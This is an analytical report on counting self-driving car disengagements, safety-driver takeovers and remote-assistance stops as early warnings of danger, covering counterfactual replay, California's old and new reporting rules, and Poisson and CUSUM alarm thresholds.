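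In 2,031 recorded takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the moment of the switch. In 78.5 per cent of these, time-to-collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than it had in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of these conflicts were over within five seconds, meaning that time-to-collision had recovered or the gap had stopped closing.

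Wang and Zhou selected these cases because the gap was still closing, so a further fall was likely unless the driver braked hard at once. The figure was lower, at 62.5 per cent, among all 3,827 takeovers that they could measure on both sides of the switch. The recordings also do not show what the system would have done if the driver had left it on, so it would be wrong to conclude that the drivers made things worse. The recordings do show that an engineer who grades urgency at the moment of the switch will often record a milder event than one who watches the next five seconds.

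The choice of threshold matters even more. Wang, Xu and colleagues called a takeover critical if, at the switch, time-to-collision was under 3 seconds or the car was less than 0.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. They found 285 such cases among 15,659 takeovers. Wang and Zhou used nine indicators, including hard braking and drifting out of lane, and reviewed 749 safety-critical cases out of 5,781. The critical share was about 2 per cent in the first paper and 13 per cent in the second, although the recordings came largely from the same collection.

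Four of the nine indicators pick out the most extreme 2 per cent of takeovers, for instance those with the fastest steering. This is a sensible way to find cases worth watching, but it would be useless as a warning if a company recalculated the cut-off every month. Each indicator would then always flag 2 per cent of takeovers, however safe or dangerous the fleet had become.

Time-to-collision also depends on the log containing the right vehicle. In 97 of the 749 cases, a vehicle visible ahead in the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared in it late or didn't match it. Wang and Zhou could not tell which component was responsible. An automatic filter based on time-to-collision might miss some of these cases, which are among those an engineer would most want to see.

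### What looming says about why drivers step in

Wang and Zhou found that takeovers are more likely when the car closes in more urgently than a person would. They measured urgency by looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap, or c/s. For the van, looming is 5 / 40, or 0.125 per second, so the van appears to the driver to grow by about an eighth every second.

They began by fitting a formula to 822 takeovers in which the driver went on following the same vehicle for at least five seconds. Leaving out a delay of about a third of a second, the formula is:

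braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

Drivers brake harder when looming is greater, and harder still at high speed or when the gap is short. For the van, the formula gives about 1.9 metres per second squared, which is moderate braking.

Wang and Zhou then applied the formula to the period before the takeover, while the system was still in control. For each moment, they started a simulated human driver one second earlier, at the car's actual speed and gap, and had the vehicle ahead move as it really had. If the real car ended that second with more looming than the simulated driver, they called the difference excess looming, meaning the car had braked less than a person probably would have.

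Of 1,887 approaches to a vehicle ahead, each followed for up to three seconds, 308 ended in a disengagement. For each extra 0.01 per second of excess looming, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20 per cent higher. At a gap of 40 metres, an extra 0.01 per second corresponds to closing only 0.4 metres a second faster than the simulated driver.

This suggests that drivers step in partly because the car responds later or more weakly than they would, but the effect is small. Adding excess looming to a statistical model that already predicted disengagements from speed, looming and similar measures raised its score from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When the researchers set the model to raise an alarm in about 5 per cent of the approaches without a takeover, it caught 148 of the 308 disengagements, and only 90 of them at least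 a second ahead.

So about half of these takeovers came with no strong sign in the motion of the two vehicles. Some of those drivers may have seen brake lights further ahead, and others may have had the social or personal reasons that Nordhoff and De Winter recorded in interviews. The formula also describes drivers who had just decided to take over, and they may brake harder than they would on an ordinary drive.

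### Grading severity

A failure can be serious without being urgent. A car that stops behind a parked lorry and does not go round it has failed, but its time-to-collision is never low. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, proposed five levels of seriousness that also cover such cases. They tested a Volkswagen van running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, on a suburban route with city streets, country roads and a stretch of motorway.

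| Level | What the reviewer concludes |
|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | An accident was highly probable without the intervention |
| Precautionary (recoverable) | The system misbehaved for a time but would probably have recovered |
| Regulatory violation | The system was about to break a traffic rule, with no immediate danger |
| Operational deadlock | The vehicle had stopped safely but could not continue |
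| False positive | The system was driving safely and legally |

The van had 30 disengagements in 236 kilometres, or about one every 8 kilometres. Twice, the computer lost its connection to the vehicle during a turn, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. Three times, the software misread a red light. Six times, the van got stuck behind vehicles parked in its lane. In another six cases, the safety driver stepped in although the van was driving safely and legally, usually because it was approaching an object and the driver doubted it would respond.

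Seegert and colleagues use "precautionary" more narrowly than usual, only for a real fault that would have passed. In the wider sense, false positives are also precautionary, because the van would have coped. Deadlocks are precautionary in neither sense, because the van needed help but nobody was in danger. Knowing the level lets an operator respond appropriately. If deadlocks double, the cause may just be more parked cars, while a doubling of critical failures would justify stopping the fleet.

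But with only 30 events, the share at each level is very uncertain. Six of the 30 were false positives, or 20 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be from 8 to 39 per cent. An expert assigned the levels afterwards from recorded data, without the safety driver's explanation, and Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is subjective. They also left out two rides because they knew the van's laser-based object detection was not working. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of normal performance, but an early warning system should keep such rides because it must also detect equipment failure.

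Vay, a company whose staff drive cars remotely from an office, sorted its interventions by cause. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) covers 25 remote drivers who drove 14,292 kilometres in Las Vegas. Each had a safety driver in the car, so the safety drivers were correcting another person instead of a machine. The study includes only the 183 interventions that followed a remote driver's mistake, and leaves out those caused by technical failures or other people's errors.

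| Cause | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Poor response to other road users or obstacles | 69 |
| Leaving the lane | 41 |
| Braking too late for a sign or signal | 35 |
| A traffic light turning red | 14 |
| Other | 24 |

The causes of interventions are useful for deciding what to fix. Drivers with less than 200 kilometres of remote experience drove 29 per cent of the distance but accounted for 83 per cent of the interventions for leaving the lane. Remote drivers had to say aloud what they were about to do, and in nearly all the cases where a beginner braked too late for a sign or light, the beginner had already called it out. The problem was therefore judging the braking, which Vay could train drivers to do.

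The cause of an intervention does not show how serious the event was. A car can leave its lane on an empty road or in front of a lorry. More than 40 per cent of the lane departures happened below 6 miles an hour, which suggests that many would have done little damage, but Hans and Adamy did not grade them by severity. They say they cannot tell from their data whether each intervention was necessary.

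### Replaying what would have happened

Companies teach safety drivers to take over whenever they feel at all uncomfortable, as the blog post *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* explains, so many of their interventions are unneeded. Counterfactual replay is an attempt to identify those. The best-documented example is in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020). The paper covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel of cars from Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project.

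The procedure has four steps:

1. Engineers take the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the operator took over, feed them to the driving software and simulate where the car would have gone over the next few seconds.
2. They compare this path with the recorded paths of everyone else nearby. If the simulated car never overlaps with anyone, they record no contact and stop.
3. If there is an overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded path with the output of a behaviour model, which brakes or swerves after a realistic delay.
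4. They check for contact again. If there is still a collision, they estimate its severity from what the car hit, how fast and at what angle.

The third step is needed because other road users responded to what the car really did. In Waymo's example, the car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. In a simple replay, the automated car would keep slowing while the car behind held its recorded speed and ran into it. The real driver would probably have slowed down too.

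Waymo used the software version that was in the car at the time. A newer version would have made the results look better than they were, because engineers had already used these events to improve it.

More than 99.9 per cent of disengagements led to no simulated contact. In 27 of the 29 simulated contacts the paper lists, the operator had avoided contact altogether. In the other two, a real collision happened but would have been somewhat worse without the operator. Another 18 contacts actually happened, including one during a further 65,000 miles that the cars drove with nobody at the wheel.

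| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Minor injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Minor injury possible, airbag in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Anything worse | 0 | 0 |

If at least 27 disengagements make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one about every 226 miles. Replay therefore reduced a mostly irrelevant count to the few events that mattered. But 29 events in a year is only two or three a month, so a company would struggle to notice a change from one month to the next. It could count more events by including near misses, which Waymo also looks for in its replays.

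A system can drive badly even when the replay shows no contact. The blog post gives the example of a car that weaves out of its lane when nobody is nearby. The same fault could kill someone on a busier road, so an operator looking for early signs of danger should count it.

### How much depends on the simulated road users

The verdict in the third step can depend on a fraction of a second. Suppose the slowing car and the car behind it are both travelling at 15 metres a second, 20 metres apart. The automated car brakes to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, and the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay. The gap shrinks by 15 metres for every second of delay. The operator's intervention was unnecessary if the driver responds in 1 second and stops 5 metres short, but necessary if the driver takes 1.5 seconds and hits the automated car at about 16 kilometres an hour.

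Real drivers vary by at least that much, but the model in Waymo's paper gave a single response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues chose this for simplicity. They acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some of the harmless replays might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted. One of the five simulated airbag collisions involved a car coming the wrong way at night. The engineers made the plausible but uncertain judgement that its driver was too impaired or tired to swerve, so in the replay Waymo's car stops and the other car hits it at 29 miles an hour.

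An overly cautious driver model can hide danger. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulates how a standard driver model responds when the vehicle in front brakes. With the model's default settings, the simulated driver kept such a large gap that there were no collisions. The researchers had to include drivers ranging from timid to aggressive to get realistic results. In *Rolling Ahead Diffusion for Traffic Scene Simulation* (2025), two settings of the same traffic model produced collision rates of 1.9 and 2.4 per cent. In one scene, a simulated road user failed to react under one setting but avoided the collision under the other. Neither study tested Waymo's model, which is proprietary, so an outsider cannot rule out similar problems in it.

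Waymo later made a similar choice explicit in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), which compares its cars with a simulated human driver whose response time comes from data on people who had their eyes on the road. Changing one number in the model makes this driver respond faster or slower, which makes the test harder or easier to pass. Waymo uses this model to set a standard for the car, but changing the same kind of number in a replay would change how many interventions count as necessary.

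Researchers have tried to check whether simulated people behave like real ones. *SimNet* (2021) measured how far simulated road users strayed from the real ones' positions, and whether they ran into a stationary car ahead. But matching ordinary traffic is a weak test for replay, because replay matters most in emergencies. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) offers a more relevant test by comparing reaction times and braking in simulated crashes with those in real ones. It reports a better match than earlier methods achieved. However, a model can get the overall spread of reaction times right and still be wrong about the driver in a particular event.

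No one can directly check whether a particular intervention was necessary, because the operator did intervene. An indirect check is to remove the operators and see whether collisions occur about as often as the replays implied. *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, covers Waymo's first million miles with nobody at the wheel, in parts of California and Arizona. There were no reported injuries and two collisions comparable to those in a national database of police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. The 2020 paper reported eight actual or simulated collisions involving airbag deployment in about 6.1 million miles, or 1.3 per million.

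The similarity between the two figures only weakly supports the replays. Airbag deployment and towing are different thresholds for counting a collision, and some of the places differed. Two collisions in a million miles are also compatible with a true rate of about 0.2 to 7 per million miles. A much better test would compare replays with driverless results for the same software on the same roads, over enough miles to record dozens of collisions.

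A company can also run each replay many times with different response times and record how often contact occurs. If a fifth of drivers would take longer than 1.33 seconds to respond in the example above, the intervention would count as 0.2 of a necessary one. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning such probabilities as a possible improvement. The total would then change gradually when engineers adjusted the model, instead of jumping as borderline events switched between necessary and unnecessary.

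The simulation can also be less accurate when it is used for early warning than when it is used to support a claim of safety. If replays miss half of the necessary interventions every month, the count will still double when the true number doubles. But if the company improves its behaviour model halfway through the year, the count may change for that reason alone, and the months before and after can't be compared directly. The company should therefore keep the old recordings and replay them with the new model before comparing months.

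## What public reporting rules have counted

A company can use its own logs to classify, time and replay each intervention. Outsiders see only what the company publishes or a regulator makes it report. Much of the public record on self-driving cars comes from California, where for about a decade the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collected a yearly count of disengagements from every company testing such cars on the state's roads. In April 2026 the DMV replaced that count with monthly reports of narrower kinds of event. Another Californian regulator counts long stops by driverless taxis. Seven of the main companies have refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars.

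### California's disengagement rule

The old rule, section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations (*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*), defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". A driverless car had a disengagement if it detected a failure or if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required someone to switch the technology off.

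Engineers often use "disengagement" for any switch to manual control, but the legal definition was narrower. If a driver took the wheel at the end of a planned test and nothing was wrong, the switch did not have to be reported.

Every company with a testing permit had to report disengagements, whether or not its cars carried drivers. The reporting year ran from 1 December to 30 November, and reports were due on 1 January. For each disengagement, the company had to state the type of road, whether a driver was present, whether the technology, the driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it, and, in plain language, what had caused it. The company also had to report how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

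The last reports, which the DMV announced in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), cover the year to 30 November 2025. Nine million miles is about a thirtieth of the distance without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated, so deaths could provide little evidence about the safety of these test fleets.

The reports left out a lot of automated driving. Companies did not have to include driving in simulations, on private roads, in other states or with systems below Level 3, so the private Tesla and Volvo drivers in the studies of attention would not have appeared in the reports. Companies also did not have to report disengagements during commercial operation, which needs a separate deployment permit. In a filing to a Californian regulator, Waymo (2026) reported tens of thousands of paid driverless trips a day in the state.

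The definition also left much to each company's judgement. When a safety driver takes over near a cyclist, whether safety required the takeover depends on what the car would have done next. One company might report every takeover in which the driver felt uneasy, while another might replay all its takeovers in simulation and report only those in which the car hit something.

Waymo's 2019 driving in Arizona suggests how far apart those readings could be. Waymo had at least one disengagement every 226 miles, but only one every 210,000 miles counting just those whose replays ended in contact. California's rule did not apply to those miles, but two equally safe fleets could have reported similarly different rates under it.

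### Comparing companies, and comparing a company with itself

The DMV warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". This is partly because companies interpret the rule differently and give their drivers different instructions.

A company can also lower its disengagement rate by driving more of its miles on easier roads. Suppose its drivers disengage once every 10,000 miles on motorways and ten times every 10,000 miles on city streets. If the company splits its testing equally between the two, its overall rate is 5.5 per 10,000 miles. If it moves to 90 per cent motorway driving, the rate falls to 1.9, although the cars are no better on either kind of road. The rule required companies to report the type of road for disengagements but not for miles driven, so readers could not calculate a separate rate for each type of road.

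Comparing a company's rate with its own earlier rates avoids some of these problems. If the company interprets the rule the same way every year, gives its drivers the same instructions and tests on the same roads, a rise in its rate probably means something has changed in the cars, the drivers or the traffic. The DMV intended the reports to give insight into each permit holder's activities, which is closer to this use than to ranking companies.

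But even a company's own trend can mislead if the company moves part of its operation from testing to commercial service. It would probably start with the districts its cars handle best. The reports would then leave out those miles and cover only the harder districts, so the reported rate would rise even though every car drove as well as before.

The reports also came too late to serve as a public warning, although a company could follow its own trend from week to week. A disengagement on 1 December 2024 did not have to be reported for 13 months, and the DMV announced the reports in February 2026, almost 15 months after the event. A company with a new permit had even longer, since its first report covered the period up to 30 November of the following year. A company that received a permit in January 2024, for example, did not have to report until January 2026.

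### The rules adopted in April 2026

The California DMV announced the new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For test vehicles, its *Order to Adopt* replaces the yearly disengagement report with three counts of events and a separate mileage report.

| Monthly report | Test vehicles covered | What the company counts | Due the following month |
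|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | With a driver | Takeovers in response to a malfunction that stops the system driving reliably | First business day from the 15th |
| Vehicle immobilisations | Without a driver | Stops in an active traffic lane after which someone must retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely | First business day from the 15th |
| Braking events | Both | Braking by the system at over 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, with a loss of at least 3 metres per second, where the speed limit is 35 miles an hour or more | By the 30th |
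| Mileage | Both | Miles in autonomous mode for each vehicle, split by type of permit | First business day from the 15th |

A company must report each time a test driver takes over, or brings the vehicle to a safe stop, because of a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The rules define this as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving "on a sustained basis". This includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

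A company must report a failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have ended harmlessly. Under a generous reading of the old rule, the company might have left such a failure out.

For each failure, the company gives the date, the time, the coordinates to within about 11 metres and a plain description of the cause, such as software, hardware, other road users, weather, road works or lost communications. Companies must also file a report for months with no failures, so a regulator can tell a quiet month from a missing report.

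The reports on immobilisations are more detailed. They include how long the vehicle stood still, what the company tried before sending a person, and whether the vehicle blocked emergency services or stopped on a railway line. The company must also say whether several of its vehicles were stuck within 50 metres of each other at the same time, which would help a regulator spot a fleet-wide failure.

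The reporting duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect. *USA*, a notice from the testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland, gives the effective date as 28 April 2026, so the duties begin on 26 August. September is the first full month, and companies must send most of their figures for it by 15 October 2026.

The last period covered by the old reports ended on 30 November 2025, nearly nine months before the new duties began. The new monthly reporting sections do not require companies to fill that gap. Companies never reported both counts for the same period, so nobody can use the public figures to work out how many disengagements under the old rules correspond to one system failure under the new ones, and any trend will have to start with the new data.

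The new series may also be short-lived. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, a Californian branch of the Teamsters union has promised legal action, and state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

### How the DMV described the rule it dropped

In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the change, the California DMV wrote that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that section 227.50 had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions".

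Section 227.50 covered a deactivation only if the technology had failed or safety required one, which excluded routine switches to manual. It is less clear whether it covered precautionary interventions. If the car would have coped, safety did not strictly require the driver to take over, but the driver could not have known that at the time. The DMV's February press release was closer to the old text, which it echoed in describing takeovers due to "technology failures or other concerns".

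The DMV may have been describing what companies sent in, since a cautious company would probably report doubtful cases and safety drivers produce many of them. If so, the DMV could have kept the count and asked companies to label each disengagement as routine, precautionary or necessary. The labels would have been imperfect, but readers could have used them to remove much of the noise without losing the events.

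Elsewhere in the same document, the DMV made the weaker claim that it no longer considers disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of safety performance. This is much easier to defend. A regulator can still learn something from a measure that is worse than the alternatives, especially when it changes.

Companies had pressed for the change. They jointly opposed expanding disengagement reporting, arguing that many disengagements are discretionary and that system failures and immobilisations are more directly linked to safety. In the *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department also repeated their concern that reporting routine deactivations could be burdensome. The companies had an obvious interest in dropping a number that made them look bad. But RAND, which had no such interest, had also called disengagements an imperfect measure, so the objection deserves to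 be taken seriously.

### What an early warning gains and loses

The biggest gain is that the DMV learns of problems sooner. Companies must report any system failure in September by the middle of October. Under the old rule, the delay was one to thirteen months for a company that already had a permit. The new rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or driving in bad weather, so it can respond to a worrying monthly report without shutting down the whole operation. The public may have to wait longer, because the reporting sections set no deadline for publication.

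Leaving out precautionary interventions could also make a warning clearer. In the hypothetical fleet described earlier, doubling the number of demanding situations raised total interventions by only 39 per cent. A count of only the responses to real failures would have doubled, and it would not have changed if drivers had become more nervous.

That is the best case, because it assumes that companies can identify the real failures and that all of them fit the new definition. The definition requires a malfunction, but a car can drive badly when every part works as its engineers intended. It might brake for slow traffic a little later than a person would, which is the kind of behaviour that Wang and Zhou linked to takeovers. If a software update made a fleet brake slightly later, drivers' unease might be the first sign of trouble, and the company could reasonably conclude that it had no malfunction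 to report.

The phrase "degraded or inhibited" might cover such a case. The list of causes includes weather and other road users, which suggests that the DMV meant more than broken parts. But people could still disagree about what the phrase covers, as they could with the old rule. The table applies both rules to some typical events, several of which are similar to events that Seegert and colleagues recorded in their test van.

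| Event | Old rule | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| The computer loses its connection to the steering, and the driver takes over | Reportable | Reportable |
| The software misreads a red light, and the driver brakes | Reportable | Reportable if a wrong decision counts as a malfunction |
| The driver takes over near a pedestrian, although the car would have stopped | Depends on the company's reading | Probably not reportable |
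| The driver switches to manual for a planned stop | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, and staff come to drive it away | Reportable if there was a failure or a safety need | Reportable as an immobilisation |
| A driverless car waits in a lane until remote advice gets it moving | Not reportable if it stays in autonomous mode | Not reportable |

Like the old count, the new count of failures does not reveal driver inattention, because it includes only failures to which a driver responded. If drivers became less attentive, the count would fall, and the drop would look like an improvement to a regulator.

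Braking events can help with this, since the car records them whether or not the driver was watching. For each one, the company reports the distance to the object that triggered the braking and how fast the gap was closing. The DMV can calculate the time-to-collision from these figures and see whether cars are braking later than they used to. The company also reports how the system classified the object, including "no recognized object", so repeated braking for nothing would be easy to notice.

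However, the count has gaps. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian will not brake, and if the driver brakes first, there may be no braking by the system to report. After companies objected to over-reporting, the DMV also restricted the reports to roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more, so they exclude hard braking on slower residential streets.

Companies reporting a system failure also no longer have to state who started the takeover, and they do not have to identify the vehicle or its software version. If failures double in October, an outsider cannot tell from the reports whether the rise is confined to cars with a new release. Companies still do not have to split their mileage by type of road, so they can still lower their rates by driving more on easier roads.

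Inside Global Tech notes that the new duties overlap with a federal crash-reporting order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The federal reports cannot replace the lost disengagement data, because they do not cover interventions that prevent crashes.

### Long stops by driverless taxis

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, has its own measure for driverless taxis, the "stoppage event." Waymo described it in its filing to the commission as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle "cannot proceed" without outside assistance, for example from remote staff. The DMV's new rules do not change the commission's requirements.

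This measure includes many events that the DMV's count of immobilisations leaves out. If a car stands in a lane for three minutes until a remote assistant confirms that it may go, that is a stoppage event but not an immobilisation, because nobody had to retrieve or drive the car. Waymo logged 1,593 stoppage events during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, and over 96 per cent of them ended with the car driving on by itself.

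Waymo objected to the definition in 2024, when the commission was preparing to adopt it. The company argued that without expert review, it is not always possible to be certain that a stopped car needed the remote assistant's help. In the 2026 filing, it pointed out that the count may include stops for ordinary reasons, such as a crowded merge or a stationary vehicle ahead.

Waymo is right about individual events, since a car may ask for help and then find that the road has cleared before the answer arrives. But as with replays, the count can still serve as a warning despite some misclassified cases, provided the share of stops that needed no help stays roughly the same. The commission could also avoid most of the argument by counting every stop of 120 seconds or more during which the car requested help. Software could extract the length of the stop and the request from the logs without an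 expert.

The 120-second threshold causes a different problem, because it makes the count depend on how quickly remote staff respond. If they normally get a car moving within 60 seconds, requests for help can increase without adding stoppage events. If they become busy and take 130 seconds, nearly every request produces a stoppage event, even if the cars need help no more often than before. A regulator would want to know about either change, but slow responses can be fixed with more staff or fewer cars, while more frequent requests may need better software. To tell the two apart, the regulator needs the number of requests and the response times as well as the number of long stops.

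The public does not usually see data on even the long stops. Waymo at first claimed confidentiality for its figures from the power cut, then released them voluntarily, but said it was not waiving its claim over the stoppage data in its quarterly reports to the commission. The commission's staff may therefore be able to spot a rise in stoppages that passengers and researchers cannot.

### What companies would not tell Senator Markey

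In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox with 14 questions about their remote assistance, including how often remote staff intervene. All seven companies refused to disclose the frequency, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, but most answered at least some of the other questions, such as where their staff work and how long signals take to reach them.

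The senator's report does not give the companies' reasons for refusing. In its filing to the commission, Waymo treated its stoppage figures as confidential and doubted that anyone could tell when help was necessary. The same reasons might apply here, but they concerned a different count, and the other six companies may have had their own.

The companies told Senator Markey that their cars can drive safely without remote help and will reject dangerous advice. If that is true, frequent requests for help might reflect only a cautious design, and a car that requests help whenever its system is uncertain may well be safer than one that never does. A company might fear that the public would misread a high number of requests, and Markey's office did treat frequent help as evidence against the companies' claims of autonomy.

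Remote help can also introduce danger. The office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour, which is a takeover rather than advice. Companies should report takeovers and advice separately, because a single total for remote interventions would mix them.

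A company could provide an early warning without revealing to competitors how often its cars request help. It could set the rate in one month at 100 and publish each later month relative to that, using a fixed definition of a request. Anyone could then see if the rate had doubled since the spring. The index would still need a breakdown by city, because expanding into a difficult new area would raise the overall figure even if nothing had gone wrong in the old ones.

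## How counts become a warning

A company that tracks its own intervention rate also has to correct for where its cars drive before treating a rise as a warning. It then has to decide how large a rise is too large to be chance, and how to respond.

### Correcting for where the fleet drove

Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 miles a day. Its drivers intervene once per 1,000 miles on motorways and five times per 1,000 on city streets. In April, the company moves some of its cars from motorways to city streets.

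| Road | Interventions per 1,000 miles | March: miles a day | March: interventions a day | April: miles a day | April: interventions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1 | 7,500 | 7.5 | 5,000 | 5 |
| City streets | 5 | 2,500 | 12.5 | 5,000 | 25 |
| Whole fleet | 2 in March, 3 in April | 10,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 30 |

Interventions rise by half, although the rate on each kind of road has not changed. The total can rise even when the system has improved. If a software update had cut both rates by a fifth, April's count would still have risen from 20 to 24.

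To correct for this, the company can compare each day's count with the count expected from that day's driving. It multiplies the miles on each kind of road by the usual rate there and adds up the results. For a day in April, the expected count is 5 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 30, so a count of 45 is 50 per cent above expected. A hospital could do the same with the number of patients of each kind instead of miles.

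The company can also group its interventions by weather, time of day, software version and operator. If interventions rise for only two drivers, while their colleagues on the same roads intervene as often as before, the cause is more likely a change in how those two supervise the car. These comparisons fail if the groups overlap too much. If a company gives every new release to its most cautious drivers first, for example, it cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the drivers, so it should rotate drivers between versions.

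Dividing interventions into many groups leaves too few in each. Four kinds of road, two software versions and ten drivers make 80 groups, so 20 interventions a day would give each group an average of one every four days. If the company ran a separate alarm for every group, and each alarm went off by mistake once a year, it would investigate more than one false alarm a week. It is usually better to use the groups to calculate the expected total, compare the actual total with it, and look at individual groups when the actual total is too high.

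### How much a count varies by chance

Even if nothing changes, a fleet that averages 20 interventions a day will have some days with 14 and some with 27. The usual starting point for judging such variation is the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently of each other and at a constant average rate. If the average is μ, the chance of exactly k events in a day is:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

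In this model, the variance equals the average, so the standard deviation is the square root of the average. If the average is 20 interventions a day, the standard deviation is about 4.5.

Real interventions tend to cluster more than the Poisson model predicts. Heavy rain can cause problems for every car in the city on the same afternoon. One badly marked junction can cause three interventions in ten minutes if the driver keeps switching the system back on. A faulty software release affects the whole fleet until the company withdraws it. In each case, one intervention makes another more likely, so days with very many interventions happen more often than the model predicts.

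Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, measured the extra variation in disengagements that four companies reported to California between December 2017 and November 2019. They fitted a steady trend to each company's rate per mile and calculated how far the monthly counts strayed from it. A dispersion factor of 1 means the counts varied as much as the Poisson model predicts, and a factor of 2 means their variance was twice that. The factor was 1.09 for Cruise, 1.12 for Zoox, 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI.

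Some of this extra variation may come from the fitted trend. If a company's rate fell steeply at first and slowly later, a steady trend would fit it badly and the counts would look more clustered than they were. The factors also apply to monthly counts, so a company that wants a daily alarm has to measure the variation in its own daily counts.

### Two charts for the same four days

The simplest alarm is a Shewhart chart, named after the engineer who developed it for factories in the 1920s. The company sets a limit three standard deviations above the average and investigates any day whose count exceeds it. With a baseline of 20, the limit is 20 + 3 × 4.47, or 33.4.

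Each day counts only by itself on this chart, so several moderately high days in a row never raise an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the excess from one day to the next. The company chooses the size of rise it wants to detect, here from 20 to 30 interventions a day, and works out a reference value between the two. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* gives the standard formula:

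reference value = (30 − 20) / ln(30 / 20) = 24.66

Every day, the company adds the new count to the running total and subtracts 24.66. If the result is negative, it resets the total to zero. At the baseline of 20, the total loses 4.66 on an average day, so it stays close to zero. If the average rises to 30, the total gains about 5.3 a day. The company raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which is 15 in this example.

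| Day | Interventions | Over the Shewhart limit of 33.4? | Count minus 24.66 | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | No | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 31 | No | 6.34 | 8.67 |
| 3 | 29 | No | 4.34 | 13.01 |
| 4 | 33 | No | 8.34 | 21.35 |

None of these days would raise an alarm on the Shewhart chart, but the CUSUM passes its threshold on day four. The alarm is reasonable. With a baseline of 20, a day with 27 or more interventions occurs about once in 13 days, but the chance that four given days in a row would all reach 27 is less than 1 in 25,000.

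The same method works when the amount or kind of driving changes from day to day. The reference value is 1.233 times the baseline, so each day the company subtracts 1.233 times that day's expected count. On an April day in the earlier example, with 30 expected interventions, it would subtract 37.

Public-health agencies already use CUSUMs on daily counts. *Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance*, for example, describes a Poisson CUSUM, with the same reference formula, for counts of ambulance and emergency department patients during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

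A company should run a second CUSUM to detect falls in the count, because a fall may mean that drivers have stopped intervening when they should or that part of the log is missing. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) gives the formula for this kind of chart, which adds up how far each value falls below a reference value. The chart would be slow to detect inattention, though. The 6 per cent fall in the earlier model, here from 20 a day to 18.8, would take months to distinguish from ordinary variation.

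### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold gives earlier warnings and more false alarms. The table shows how different thresholds would perform for the example fleet if its counts followed the Poisson model. The CUSUM figures are approximate, and the delay runs from the first day of the rise.

| Alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise from 20 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart limit of 33.4 | 1 year | 3.9 days |
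| CUSUM, threshold 10 | 10 months | 2.5 days |
| CUSUM, threshold 15 | 6 years | 3.4 days |
| CUSUM, threshold 20 | Nearly 50 years | 4.3 days |

When interventions rise from 20 to 30 a day, the CUSUM signals only a day and a half sooner than the Shewhart chart, at a similar rate of false alarms. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual for statistical software, describes the CUSUM as more efficient for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations, and this rise is about 2.2. The advantage is much greater for smaller rises. If interventions go up from 20 to 25 a day, the Shewhart chart takes 20 days on average to signal, while a CUSUM tuned for that rise takes between seven and eight, with about one false alarm a year.

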